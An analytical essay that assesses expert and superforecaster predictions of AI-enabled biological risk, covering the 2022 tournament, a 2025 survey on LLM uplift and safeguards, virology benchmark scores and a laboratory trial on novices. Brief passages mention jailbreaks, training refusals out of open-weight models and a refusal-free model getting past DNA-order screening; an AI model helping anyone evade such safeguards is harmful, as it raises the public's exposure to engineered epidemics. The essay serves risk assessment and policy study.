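*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) used the Delphi method to study the security risk of biological research. An analysis planned at the time was going to consider laboratory safety, whether such research could produce a weapon, and whether publishing it would make weapons easier to develop. Boddie and colleagues argued that judging these risks first required estimating how likely bioweapons were to threaten national security and how open legitimate research was to misuse, and warned that such estimates were highly uncertain. The question about publication is close to the later one about AI, since both concern how much easier an attack becomes when knowledge is easier to get.

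The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks. Fourteen of its questions were about biology, but participants had to answer only three of them. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, compares the superforecasters with the 14 experts on biological risk, eight of whom were graduate students. Their median probabilities for events by 2100 were:

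| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
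| Natural pathogen causes human extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The experts and superforecasters roughly agreed on the probability that a natural pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity, but their estimates of the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen differed by a factor of a hundred. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams and tried to persuade one another. The first two rows of the table show the medians after this debate, when the experts' estimates were still more than twice the superforecasters'.

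The organisers asked the questions in the other four rows only in surveys before and after the tournament, and kept them out of the debate because written arguments about them might have spread dangerous ideas. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly, widening what was already the largest gap between the groups. Only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey, but Williams saw the same changes among people who had answered both.

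In the main tournament, many teams started from the historical rate of great epidemics, most often put at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. Most forecasters gave a much lower chance, usually citing better medicine. There was little history of bioweapons attacks to start from. Teams disagreed about whether to count failed or suspected attacks, and most counted only confirmed ones, which made the historical rate zero for most of the questions about attacks.

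The two groups were closer when asked about a particular route to disaster. The superforecasters expected 0.68 laboratory escapes by 2050 that would kill at least 1,000 people, and the experts expected 0.5. For bioweapons attacks on that scale, the superforecasters expected two and the experts 3.4. For attacks that would kill at least 100,000 people, the experts' median was zero and the superforecasters' was slightly higher. Oddly, the experts were more worried about catastrophe but less worried about these larger attacks that might lead to one.

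Williams suggests that one or both groups had not connected their answers, or that the experts were thinking of routes that the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own. The forecasts also have different end dates, 2050 for the attacks and 2100 for the catastrophes. An expert who thinks there is a 10% chance of one such attack may also write "0" when asked how many there will be.

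Huemer's objection to Lugar's panel also applies to the tournament. The organisers recruited some experts through existential-risk organisations. In reply to a comment on Williams, they said they expected these experts to be more worried than the people at a typical health security conference. The superforecasters' past scores do not settle which group to believe, because they come mostly from questions about the near future. Williams also notes that the tournament asked for overall probabilities, so forecasters had to guess which policies governments would adopt. She suggests asking for forecasts conditional on particular policies, as a 2025 survey of biosecurity experts did.

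### What the absence of an attack shows

None of the attacks that Lugar asked about had happened by 2024, according to Booker and colleagues, who conclude that his experts were poor predictors. Some of them certainly were. A person who gave a 97% chance of a biological attack within ten years gave only a 3% chance to what happened. But the median answer was 20%, which left an 80% chance of no attack. A writer on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid. That is a mistake about probability, because a forecaster who gives an attack a 10% chance expects no attack nine times out of ten.

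Booker and colleagues extend the test to twenty years by assuming that each five-year estimate holds for four periods. At 55% per period, the chance of no attack in twenty years is 4%, and at 15% it is 52%. Their conclusion that nearly all the experts should have answered below 10% is too strict, since twenty years without an attack is about as likely as not at 15%. The test also applies the experts' forecasts for 2005 to 2010 to later periods, such as 2020 to 2025, that they did not forecast.

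Booker and colleagues also started with the spread of survey answers about a nuclear attack within ten years and updated it to reflect that none had occurred. The average fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offered this as an illustration because they doubted the survey was good enough to use as a starting point.

The record of past attacks is even less useful for estimating small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an attack at 20% per decade and another at 2%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. After two decades without an attack, the observer should be about 60% confident in the lower figure. Reaching 95% would take about 145 years without an attack. If the forecasts are instead 2% and 0.2%, two decades without an attack raise confidence in the lower figure only to 51%, and reaching 95% would take about 1,600 years. Disputes about AI and biology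 are often about probabilities in this lower range, between 0.2% and 2% per decade.

The tournament's forecasts will also be slow to test. If attacks happen at a steady rate, the experts' figure of 3.4 attacks by 2050 implies a 62% chance of none in the first four years, and the superforecasters' figure of two implies a 75% chance. The chances of none by 2050 are 3% and 14%, so that outcome would count against both groups, but more heavily against the experts. The earliest biological questions, due to be settled in 2024, were about malaria deaths and mRNA vaccines, and someone who follows public health closely could do well on both and still be wrong about terrorism.

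Warnings can also make an attack less likely. Lugar published his survey to draw attention to weak controls on dangerous weapons, and four-fifths of his respondents said their own governments spent too little on the problem. If governments then spent more, or if better defences led terrorists to give up on biological weapons, the attack might have been as likely as the experts estimated at the time.

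## The 2025 survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters

Lugar's respondents and the Homeland Security experts gave their estimates before anyone could ask a chatbot for help with laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes two early experiments on AI help with planning biological attacks. In one, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to plan an attack. In the other, which had 45 participants, RAND researchers gave some teams only the internet and others the internet plus an LLM. The teams with an LLM did not produce significantly better plans. Besides a plan, an attack requires intent, materials and laboratory skill, so neither experiment could show how much AI changes the probability of an epidemic.

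In late 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, began asking a panel that question. Williams, Righetti and colleagues reported the answers in July 2025 in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute calls this the largest study ever of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of biological weapons.

### The panel and its questions

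The panel consisted of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts came from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, eleven in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory biology only. Most (78%) had a doctorate, usually in biology or medicine. The superforecasters were invited for their strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

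All respondents estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The year and the death toll made this more precise than Lugar's question. The respondents then made conditional forecasts of the same risk under thirteen different assumptions about what LLMs could do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, these forecasts assumed that LLMs had reached a given result in the first quarter of 2026. The gap of about two years presumably gave people time to use the new ability.

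Some of the assumptions were about written tests. In one, an LLM matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In another, it performed strongly on long questions about creating biological threats. Other assumptions were about what people could do with AI's help, such as 10% or 50% of non-experts being able to make live influenza virus. For the 10% and 50% assumptions, the organisers also asked how the risk would change if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

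### The forecasts

The experts' medians were:

| Assumption | Annual risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline risk) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3%. At 1.5% it is about 14%.

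The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median. With 46 experts, this interval runs from about the 16th lowest answer to the 31st, so it covers only the middle third of the panel. It shows how much the median might have moved if the organisers had drawn a different 46 people from the same pool, not how far the experts disagreed or how wrong they might all be.

Disagreement on this subject is much wider than that. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters a nearly identical baseline question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

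The experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, unlike in the 2022 tournament. One reason may be that this question was about a nearer and smaller event than extinction.

News coverage described the result as a fivefold increase, which is the ratio of the two medians and not necessarily the increase a typical expert expected. Suppose three experts give baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, and raise them to 1.5%, 0.6% and 2%, respectively, if AI passes the test. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though two of the three experts only doubled their estimates.

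### Forecasts about safeguards

The safeguards covered AI models and companies that make DNA and RNA to order. Developers would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and add protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Major economies would require the DNA and RNA companies to screen the customer and the sequence. No law required this when the study came out, according to TIME.

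In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza virus, the two groups of safeguards together lowered the median risk estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk. They also brought the estimate close to baseline in the scenario where 10% of non-experts could.

These questions are hard to interpret because the assumption and the safeguard partly contradict each other. If the safeguards worked, AI would not enable half of non-experts to do anything dangerous. The sensible reading is that the 50% describes what a model could enable people to do without safeguards. A respondent who instead imagined that non-experts had already learned the skill would expect restrictions on AI models to achieve much less.

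The forecast also depends on governments and companies adopting all of these measures, and since 2025 the AI measures have been only partly in place. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The model is among the highest scorers on the text-only part of the same virology test. Reflection AI trained it to refuse harmful requests, but people who have a model's weights can usually train its refusals away.

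Refusals are also imperfect in proprietary models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, compared with over 90% for the best models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, also tested a version of the model without refusals. This version could reliably get past one commercial program for screening DNA orders, although the method would be inconvenient in practice. The experts estimated how well screening would work against people who had AI help in the laboratory. If AI also helps those people avoid the screening, the 0.4% is probably too low. The National Research Council raised the same problem of adaptation in 2008.

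### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 1.5% forecast depends on the Virology Capabilities Test, designed by SecureBio. According to SecureBio, the test's 322 questions cover the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory, including knowledge that is rarely written down and the ability to interpret images. They focus mostly on working out why an experiment failed. They include methods that could be misused but leave out openly hazardous material.

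Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the survey, told TIME that troubleshooting has been one of the main obstacles for terrorists who want to make a biological weapon, and that a chatbot that is good at it could make the necessary expertise available to many more people.

Most experts expected AI to reach each of the capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought that AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030. After seeing how much weight the panel gave to this result, Williams and colleagues ran a baselining study, which measured how well human teams do on the test for comparison with AI models. Working with SecureBio, they found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already matched the top team. The last respondents had answered the survey in February. The institute thinks models had probably also reached the assumed level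 on the long questions about biological threats.

The respondents could not have looked up the answer, because SecureBio did not publish its first results until that April. But the models were already close to o3's level when the survey started. This table gives the scores up to November 2025 from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that collects results on the test. The last two scores are SecureBio's own.

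| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (before release) | April 2026 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

Scores of around 50% are high for this test, which is very hard for people too. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored higher than every expert who took the full test, although SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions. The best models now score well above the level that the panel thought AI would reach after 2030.

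This is the only part of the survey that can be checked against events so far, and most of the panel was wrong by more than five years. In Cooke's terms it was an accidental seed question. But it is only one question, and it tested what the panel knew about AI progress. The organisers recruited people for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity or for their forecasting record, so it is not very surprising that they were behind on AI. Their estimates of how many people want to cause an epidemic, or how hard it is to make a virus, could still be good.

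The mistake does affect the baseline, however. A forecaster's baseline has to equal the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. For example, a forecaster whose answers match both medians and who gives AI a 10% chance of matching the top team by early 2026 must put the risk at about 0.17% if AI fails to do so, because 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% is about 0.3%. No one with those median answers could have put AI's chance above 20%, because then even zero risk in the other case would leave the average above 0.3%. Forecasters who gave the 0.3% baseline were therefore assuming that AI would probably not be this good at virology for years. When o3 turned out to be that good, someone who stood by their conditional forecast should have raised their estimate to 1.5%.

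### Whether the forecasts describe a cause

TIME reported the result under the headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, which implies that AI's skill at virology causes the extra risk. But the worlds in which AI passes the test may differ from the rest in many other ways, which a causal estimate would hold fixed.

The panel expected AI to match top virologists after 2030, so a match by early 2026 would have been a sign to them that AI in general was advancing much faster than they thought. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of fast AI progress, which would bring an epidemic risk of 1.5% a year through abilities unrelated to virology, such as better planning or automated laboratories. With slow progress, the risk is 0.17%. Suppose also that AI passes the virology test early only if progress is fast, and that the skill the test measures is useless to terrorists.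 This forecaster would still give a baseline risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% if AI passes the test early. Both forecasts would be reasonable, but removing all knowledge of virology from AI models would not reduce the risk.

Fast progress could also make the difference too small, since it might bring better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks. Most people who worry about AI and biology probably expect the harmful effects to come first.

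The medians are weak evidence that something like this happened. The median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a written test, and to 1.25% if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If the experts were thinking only about what each ability would allow people to do, the second forecast should have been higher, because a test score is at most a step towards the practical ability. Justen points out that most biology benchmarks measure what models know and not what they can do. Chance could explain the order of the two medians, but it is hard to explain why they are so close. Perhaps the experts treated every scenario as a sign of fast AI progress, or had a rough sense that AI would make the risk several times higher and applied it whichever ability the question named.

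The experts forecast that restricting access to AI models and to synthetic DNA would remove most of the added risk, which suggests they were thinking of people misusing the models to make pathogens. The whole increase is therefore unlikely to reflect general changes in the world that no safeguard would affect. These forecasts don't show that virology was the important skill, because restricting a model limits access to all its abilities.

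Luca Righetti, one of the survey's co-authors, addressed the causal question more directly in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He built a simple model from historical cases, expert estimates and the rates of similar events. If AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also produces significant results in a study of how well people plan an attack, the annual probability in the model of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. This increase is similar in proportion to the survey's, although it covers only lone attackers and a smaller gain in skill. It only weakly confirms the survey's result, because the model also uses expert judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute helped with a survey for it. However, the model's inputs are explicit, so critics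 can dispute specific numbers.

Which reading matters depends on the decision. A health ministry deciding how many vaccines to stockpile can use the conditional forecast, because it needs to know how likely an epidemic is, whatever the cause. A company deciding whether to restrict its model's answers about virology needs to know the causal effect of those answers. The survey was designed to help with safeguards, but most of its questions produced conditional forecasts.

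AI has now passed the test, but the experts made their forecasts when they thought this was years away. If little else has changed, they may decide that the test was easier than they had thought and that passing it means less. This would be reasonable, and it would put their forecast well below 1.5%. The baseline question that Parry and colleagues asked after o3 had passed the test gives some support for this, because the median was still 0.3%. But those were different people, some of whom may not have known about the result, and their question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Asking the original panel again would be a better check, and the institute told TIME it planned to do so.

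### Order, anchoring and accidents

Respondents gave their baseline forecast first and then considered how AI would change it. If they stayed too close to the baseline, their later forecasts would have been too low. The same tendency may also have pulled the safeguard forecast of 0.4% back towards the baseline, because respondents who had just been told that strong protections were in place could easily return to it.

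The questions could have pushed the forecasts up as well. TIME reports that the organisers asked how much the risk would increase if AI could match a team of experts. If the questionnaire used similar words, it presupposed an increase. Even with neutral wording, respondents would infer from thirteen AI scenarios in a row that the organisers thought AI mattered, and someone who gave the same 0.3% to all of them might feel they had not done the exercise properly.

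One test for these effects would be to randomly assign half the panel to estimate only the baseline and the other half only the conditional risk. With 23 experts in each half, though, the medians would be much less precise, and a difference between them could easily be due to chance. Asking everyone both questions avoids that problem and makes people think about how the two numbers are related. A larger study could ask some experts both questions and others only one.

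The institute's definition of "human-caused" in the later survey covers accidental releases, such as a laboratory leak, as well as attacks. If the 2025 respondents understood the phrase the same way, part of the 0.3% is the risk of accidents. The 2022 forecasts give a rough idea of its size. Among expected events that would kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, laboratory escapes made up about a quarter for the superforecasters and an eighth for the experts. If a quarter of the baseline is accidents and AI does not affect them, an increase from 0.3% to 1.5% means that the risk of attack rises about sixfold instead of fivefold. If accidents are half of the baseline, it rises ninefold. AI could also cause more accidents by helping inexperienced people work with viruses, in which case some of the increase would not be due to terrorism.

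This matters more for the safeguards. If half of the 0.3% baseline is accidents that AI doesn't affect, a total risk of 0.4% would be 0.15% from accidents and 0.25% from attacks. The total would be a third above the baseline, but the risk of attack would be two-thirds higher than its baseline.

### Who took part

Huemer's objection to panels of worried experts applies to the attendees of AI-biosecurity workshops and the think-tank researchers. It applies less to the molecular biologists, though those willing to answer a long questionnaire about AI and epidemics may have been more concerned than colleagues who were not. The institute also worked closely with SecureBio, which wrote the test, measured the models' scores and employed one of the survey's authors. This gave the study data that nobody else had, but it also meant that the test's designers helped show how much the test mattered.

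The superforecasters are the best evidence against a strong effect of this kind. The institute selected them for accuracy, they had no professional interest in biological weapons, and their answers were similar to the biosecurity experts'. The panel also does not look especially alarmist next to the experts of 2022, whose median for an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity by 2100 was 10.25%, or about 0.14% a year. That is nearly half of the 2025 baseline, for an event about 800 times as deadly. Some of the difference is probably due to the dates, since the risk could grow over the century, but at least some of it must come from who was on the panel.

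The survey's co-authors have not claimed that its numbers are precise. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, another co-author, said of the 2022 tournament that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the results could be too high or too low. He thought it was still important to record the forecasts and compare them. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, told TIME in 2025 that AI's near-term abilities do seem able to increase the risk meaningfully and that there are good policy responses. That is a fair summary of the survey's evidence on the direction of the change, but it is less helpful to someone setting a risk threshold, who needs to know whether the risk is nearer 0.3% or 1.5%.

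## Forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

The virology test measures AI models' knowledge, and the 2025 panel had to guess how much that knowledge would help someone in a laboratory. That summer Active Site, a nonprofit that studies biological risks from new technologies, ran a randomised trial to measure that effect. While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the result. These predictions could be checked within months, which is rarely possible for expert forecasts about AI and biology.

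### The trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people near Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology. These included o3, which had already matched the best team on the virology test.

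Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps in rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and nobody had to buy supplies or set up a laboratory. The preregistered main measure was the share of each group that completed the three "core" tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed them (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

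Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result because so few succeeded. If two more people with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it, the success rates would have been 7.8% and 5.3%, and AI would have appeared to raise success by about half. Hong and colleagues estimate the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

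The trial was too small because the researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

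The rest of the evidence leans towards a small benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one model, they estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they added this analysis only after few people had finished, it is weaker evidence than the one they had registered. Tasks in cyber trials can also be too hard to show whether AI helps. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, nearly all the participants failed the more difficult attacks with or without AI.

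### What the forecasters expected

Before the trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would complete the core tasks. The table gives their median answers and, in brackets, the number of people each percentage represents.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% (9) | 27% (21) | 2.3 |
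| Superforecasters | 8% (6) | 16% (12) | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% (23) | 40% (31) | 1.3 |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% (14) | 40.4% (31) | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% (5) | 5.2% (4) | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group was not clearly wrong. At that success rate, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The overall forecast of 27% for the AI group was clearly too high. At that rate, four or fewer of 77 people would succeed in less than one in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen in only about four in a thousand.

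The forecasters estimated that AI would multiply a beginner's chances by 2.3. That ratio lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial does not show that they were wrong. It does show that few beginners can do this work in eight weeks, with or without AI. A senior author of the trial, writing for the AI-testing nonprofit METR (2026), says that how much novices could do had previously been a major point of disagreement.

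The researchers' planning assumptions, which drew on expert advice and pilot tests, were further from the actual result than the forecasters' median. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters of social science experiments also tend to overestimate treatment effects. Knowing this would have given even a forecaster with no knowledge of biology good reason to lower their estimates.

### Whether the superforecasters were better

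The superforecasters' medians were the closest to the result and the virologists' the furthest away. It is less certain that the difference would hold up with other people from the same groups. Parry and colleagues ran four t-tests, which compare the groups' averages:

| Comparison | Group being forecast | Medians | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | Internet and AI | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
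| Virologists and everyone else | Internet only | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | Internet and AI | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | Internet only | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The last one is surprisingly high for medians of 8.2% and 20%, probably because a few superforecasters gave very high answers, which raise an average but barely change a median. A test designed for medians would have suited the claim better.

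Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new groups at random from the real forecasters and recalculating the medians. In more than 75% of the draws, the superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups in the trial, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. They call this order robust, which is generous, since up to a quarter of the draws gave a different one.

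The scores of individual forecasters are better evidence. Parry and colleagues gave each person an S-score, which measures how accurate and informative percentile forecasts are, on 12 questions about the trial. Scores of this type usually include a penalty for the distance between each percentile and the truth, so a narrow range scores best if it is close to the truth and badly if it is not. The 15 people with the best scores, about a fifth of the total, were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If scores were unrelated to group, the top 15 would include ten or more superforecasters about 1.6% of the time and no virologists about 1.5% of the time.

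Those odds exaggerate the evidence somewhat. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cut at one-fifth was arbitrary, and all 12 questions concerned the same 153 people. When the tasks were harder than expected, anyone who had given low numbers gained on several questions at once. Calleo found the same problem with correlated seed questions.

### Skill or pessimism

The true success rates were below every group's median forecast, so the lowest forecast was the most accurate, regardless of why it was low. The superforecasters had also been the less worried group in the 2022 tournament. A habit of giving low estimates for dramatic events would explain both results, even if the superforecasters had no special understanding of laboratories.

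One of the core tasks could help separate the two explanations. More than half of the internet-only participants completed it, far more than the researchers had expected, so a forecaster who was pessimistic about everything would have predicted this result badly. But Parry and colleagues give only a combined score for the 12 questions, so it is unclear whether the superforecasters predicted it.

Going by the ratios in the table, the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate, while the virologists expected it to rise by only a third. That is a ratio of about 1.3, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks together. The virologists were badly wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but if anything they were closer than the superforecasters on how much AI would help, which is what the trial was designed to measure. The comparison is rough because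 a success rate that starts high has less room to multiply. In percentage points, the two groups expected similar gains, 8 for the superforecasters and 10 for the virologists.

The superforecasters probably did show some skill at judging how hard an unfamiliar job is for an untrained person. A forecaster can approach that question by recalling how often ambitious eight-week projects fail. Virologists have forgotten what it was like to be unable to do these tasks, and many of the beginners they have seen were presumably supervised students. The trial is not evidence that superforecasters know more than virologists about what AI adds.

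### Estimates of epidemic risk after the result

The same 77 people had also answered the baseline question about a human-caused outbreak in 2028, with a median of 0.3%. Among the 15 who predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, nearly as wide as the same range for all 77. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on the trial would have changed the combined estimate by less than the spread among their individual estimates.

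Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 best forecasters had the least to learn from the result, but six lowered their estimates, one raised theirs, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the trial, because by the second survey the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts. This feedback step of a Delphi panel tends to draw people towards the middle, which might explain why some raised their estimates after learning that AI had helped less than expected. The range of answers narrowed considerably, which Parry and colleagues attribute to both the trial result and the shared forecasts. A comparison group that saw the other forecasts but not the result would have separated the two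 effects.

The respondents also estimated the risk for several possible results of a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if about 5% of participants succeeded with AI, as in 2025, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded. Parry and colleagues add that most forecasters saw a strong link between success in these tasks and the ability to make an influenza virus.

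The three medians rise almost linearly with the success rate. Each additional percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk, and extending the line back to a success rate of zero leaves a risk of about 0.2%. This rough extrapolation suggests that two-thirds of the risk the forecasters saw does not depend on what beginners can do in a laboratory. It would come from accidents, trained scientists and governments, which the trial did not study. This helps explain why the forecasts changed little after the result.

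Another pair of answers is harder to reconcile. Before the result, the median forecasts were that 27% of beginners with AI would succeed in 2025 and that the 2028 risk was 0.3%. A finding of 25% in 2026 would have been no worse than expected, so it should not have more than doubled the risk estimate to 0.7%. The medians may come from different people. Alternatively, the forecasters may have taken a jump from 5% to 25% in one year as a sign that AI was improving quickly in general, in which case the 0.7% is partly a forecast about 2028 models. It was also unclear in the 2025 survey whether a conditional forecast described a cause.

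Forecasts like these are still useful because people wrote them down before the evidence arrived. Without them, people can call a fivefold uplift alarming or expected, depending on how worried they are about AI, and never have to admit that they changed their minds. METR recommends recording predictions in advance for this reason, and says the 2025 result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

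### Waiting for a repeat

As of early November 2026, no group appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for evidence about AI models and novices in a laboratory. Reflection AI says that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. The company did compare how much its Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, help novices write a plan, and found that Beam helped less, but that comparison involved no laboratory work. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for a research fellowship, mentions randomised laboratory trials among the director's current projects but gives no results.

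METR wants a trial of this kind about every six months. Four new frontier models came out while the first trial was running, and that trial took four people more than a year to set up. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as a good biology benchmark.

The forecasters expect a repeat of the trial to find little change. After learning the 2025 result, they gave a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026, with the middle half of answers between 6% and 7.5%, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77 people, that is a rise from about five successes to eight. A trial of that size could not reliably detect this rise, because eight or more people would succeed about one time in six even if the true rate were still 7%.

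Some evidence suggests that 7% is too low. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to check whether the 2025 result proved that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, as some people thought. Tacit knowledge is know-how that comes only with practice and that a chatbot cannot pass on. One of the core tasks began with a choice that required only a computer, and the models often got it wrong. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this point as choosing correctly. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

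The success rate for the practical part of the task was 41%, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed this task instead of 12. The true figure would probably be lower than 25, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. But if the share completing all three core tasks also doubled, it would reach about 10%, nearly what the forecasters expect for 2030. Some of the researchers work for SecureBio, which has a stake in whether scores on its virology test are meaningful. Their account is easy to check, though, because whether a choice of materials is correct doesn't depend on who is judging it.

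Tests of written work have shown more uplift from AI than the laboratory trial did. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions as those with only the internet, and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital than for physical work. The fivefold uplift in the forecasters' scenario is a different measure, because it concerned people completing the work in a laboratory.

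### Too slow on the test, too fast in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel expected AI to take several years longer than it did to match the best virologists on the written test. The trial's forecasters then expected about one in four beginners to succeed with models of that standard, but only about one in twenty did. The panel underestimated AI and the trial's forecasters overestimated it, so shifting all expert forecasts in this field in one direction would not correct them.

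A single mistaken assumption could produce both errors. Suppose people assume that a model able to beat virologists on a test would help a beginner about as much as a virologist at the next bench. Such a model would be remarkable, so they will think it is many years away. When a model reaches that score sooner than they expected, they will expect it to give beginners that much help. The same assumption would also explain why the 2025 panel treated a test score and a practical skill as about equally dangerous.

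The trial suggests why the models' test scores did not match the practical help they gave. Hong and colleagues observe that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the AI group found AI less helpful in the eighth week than in the second.

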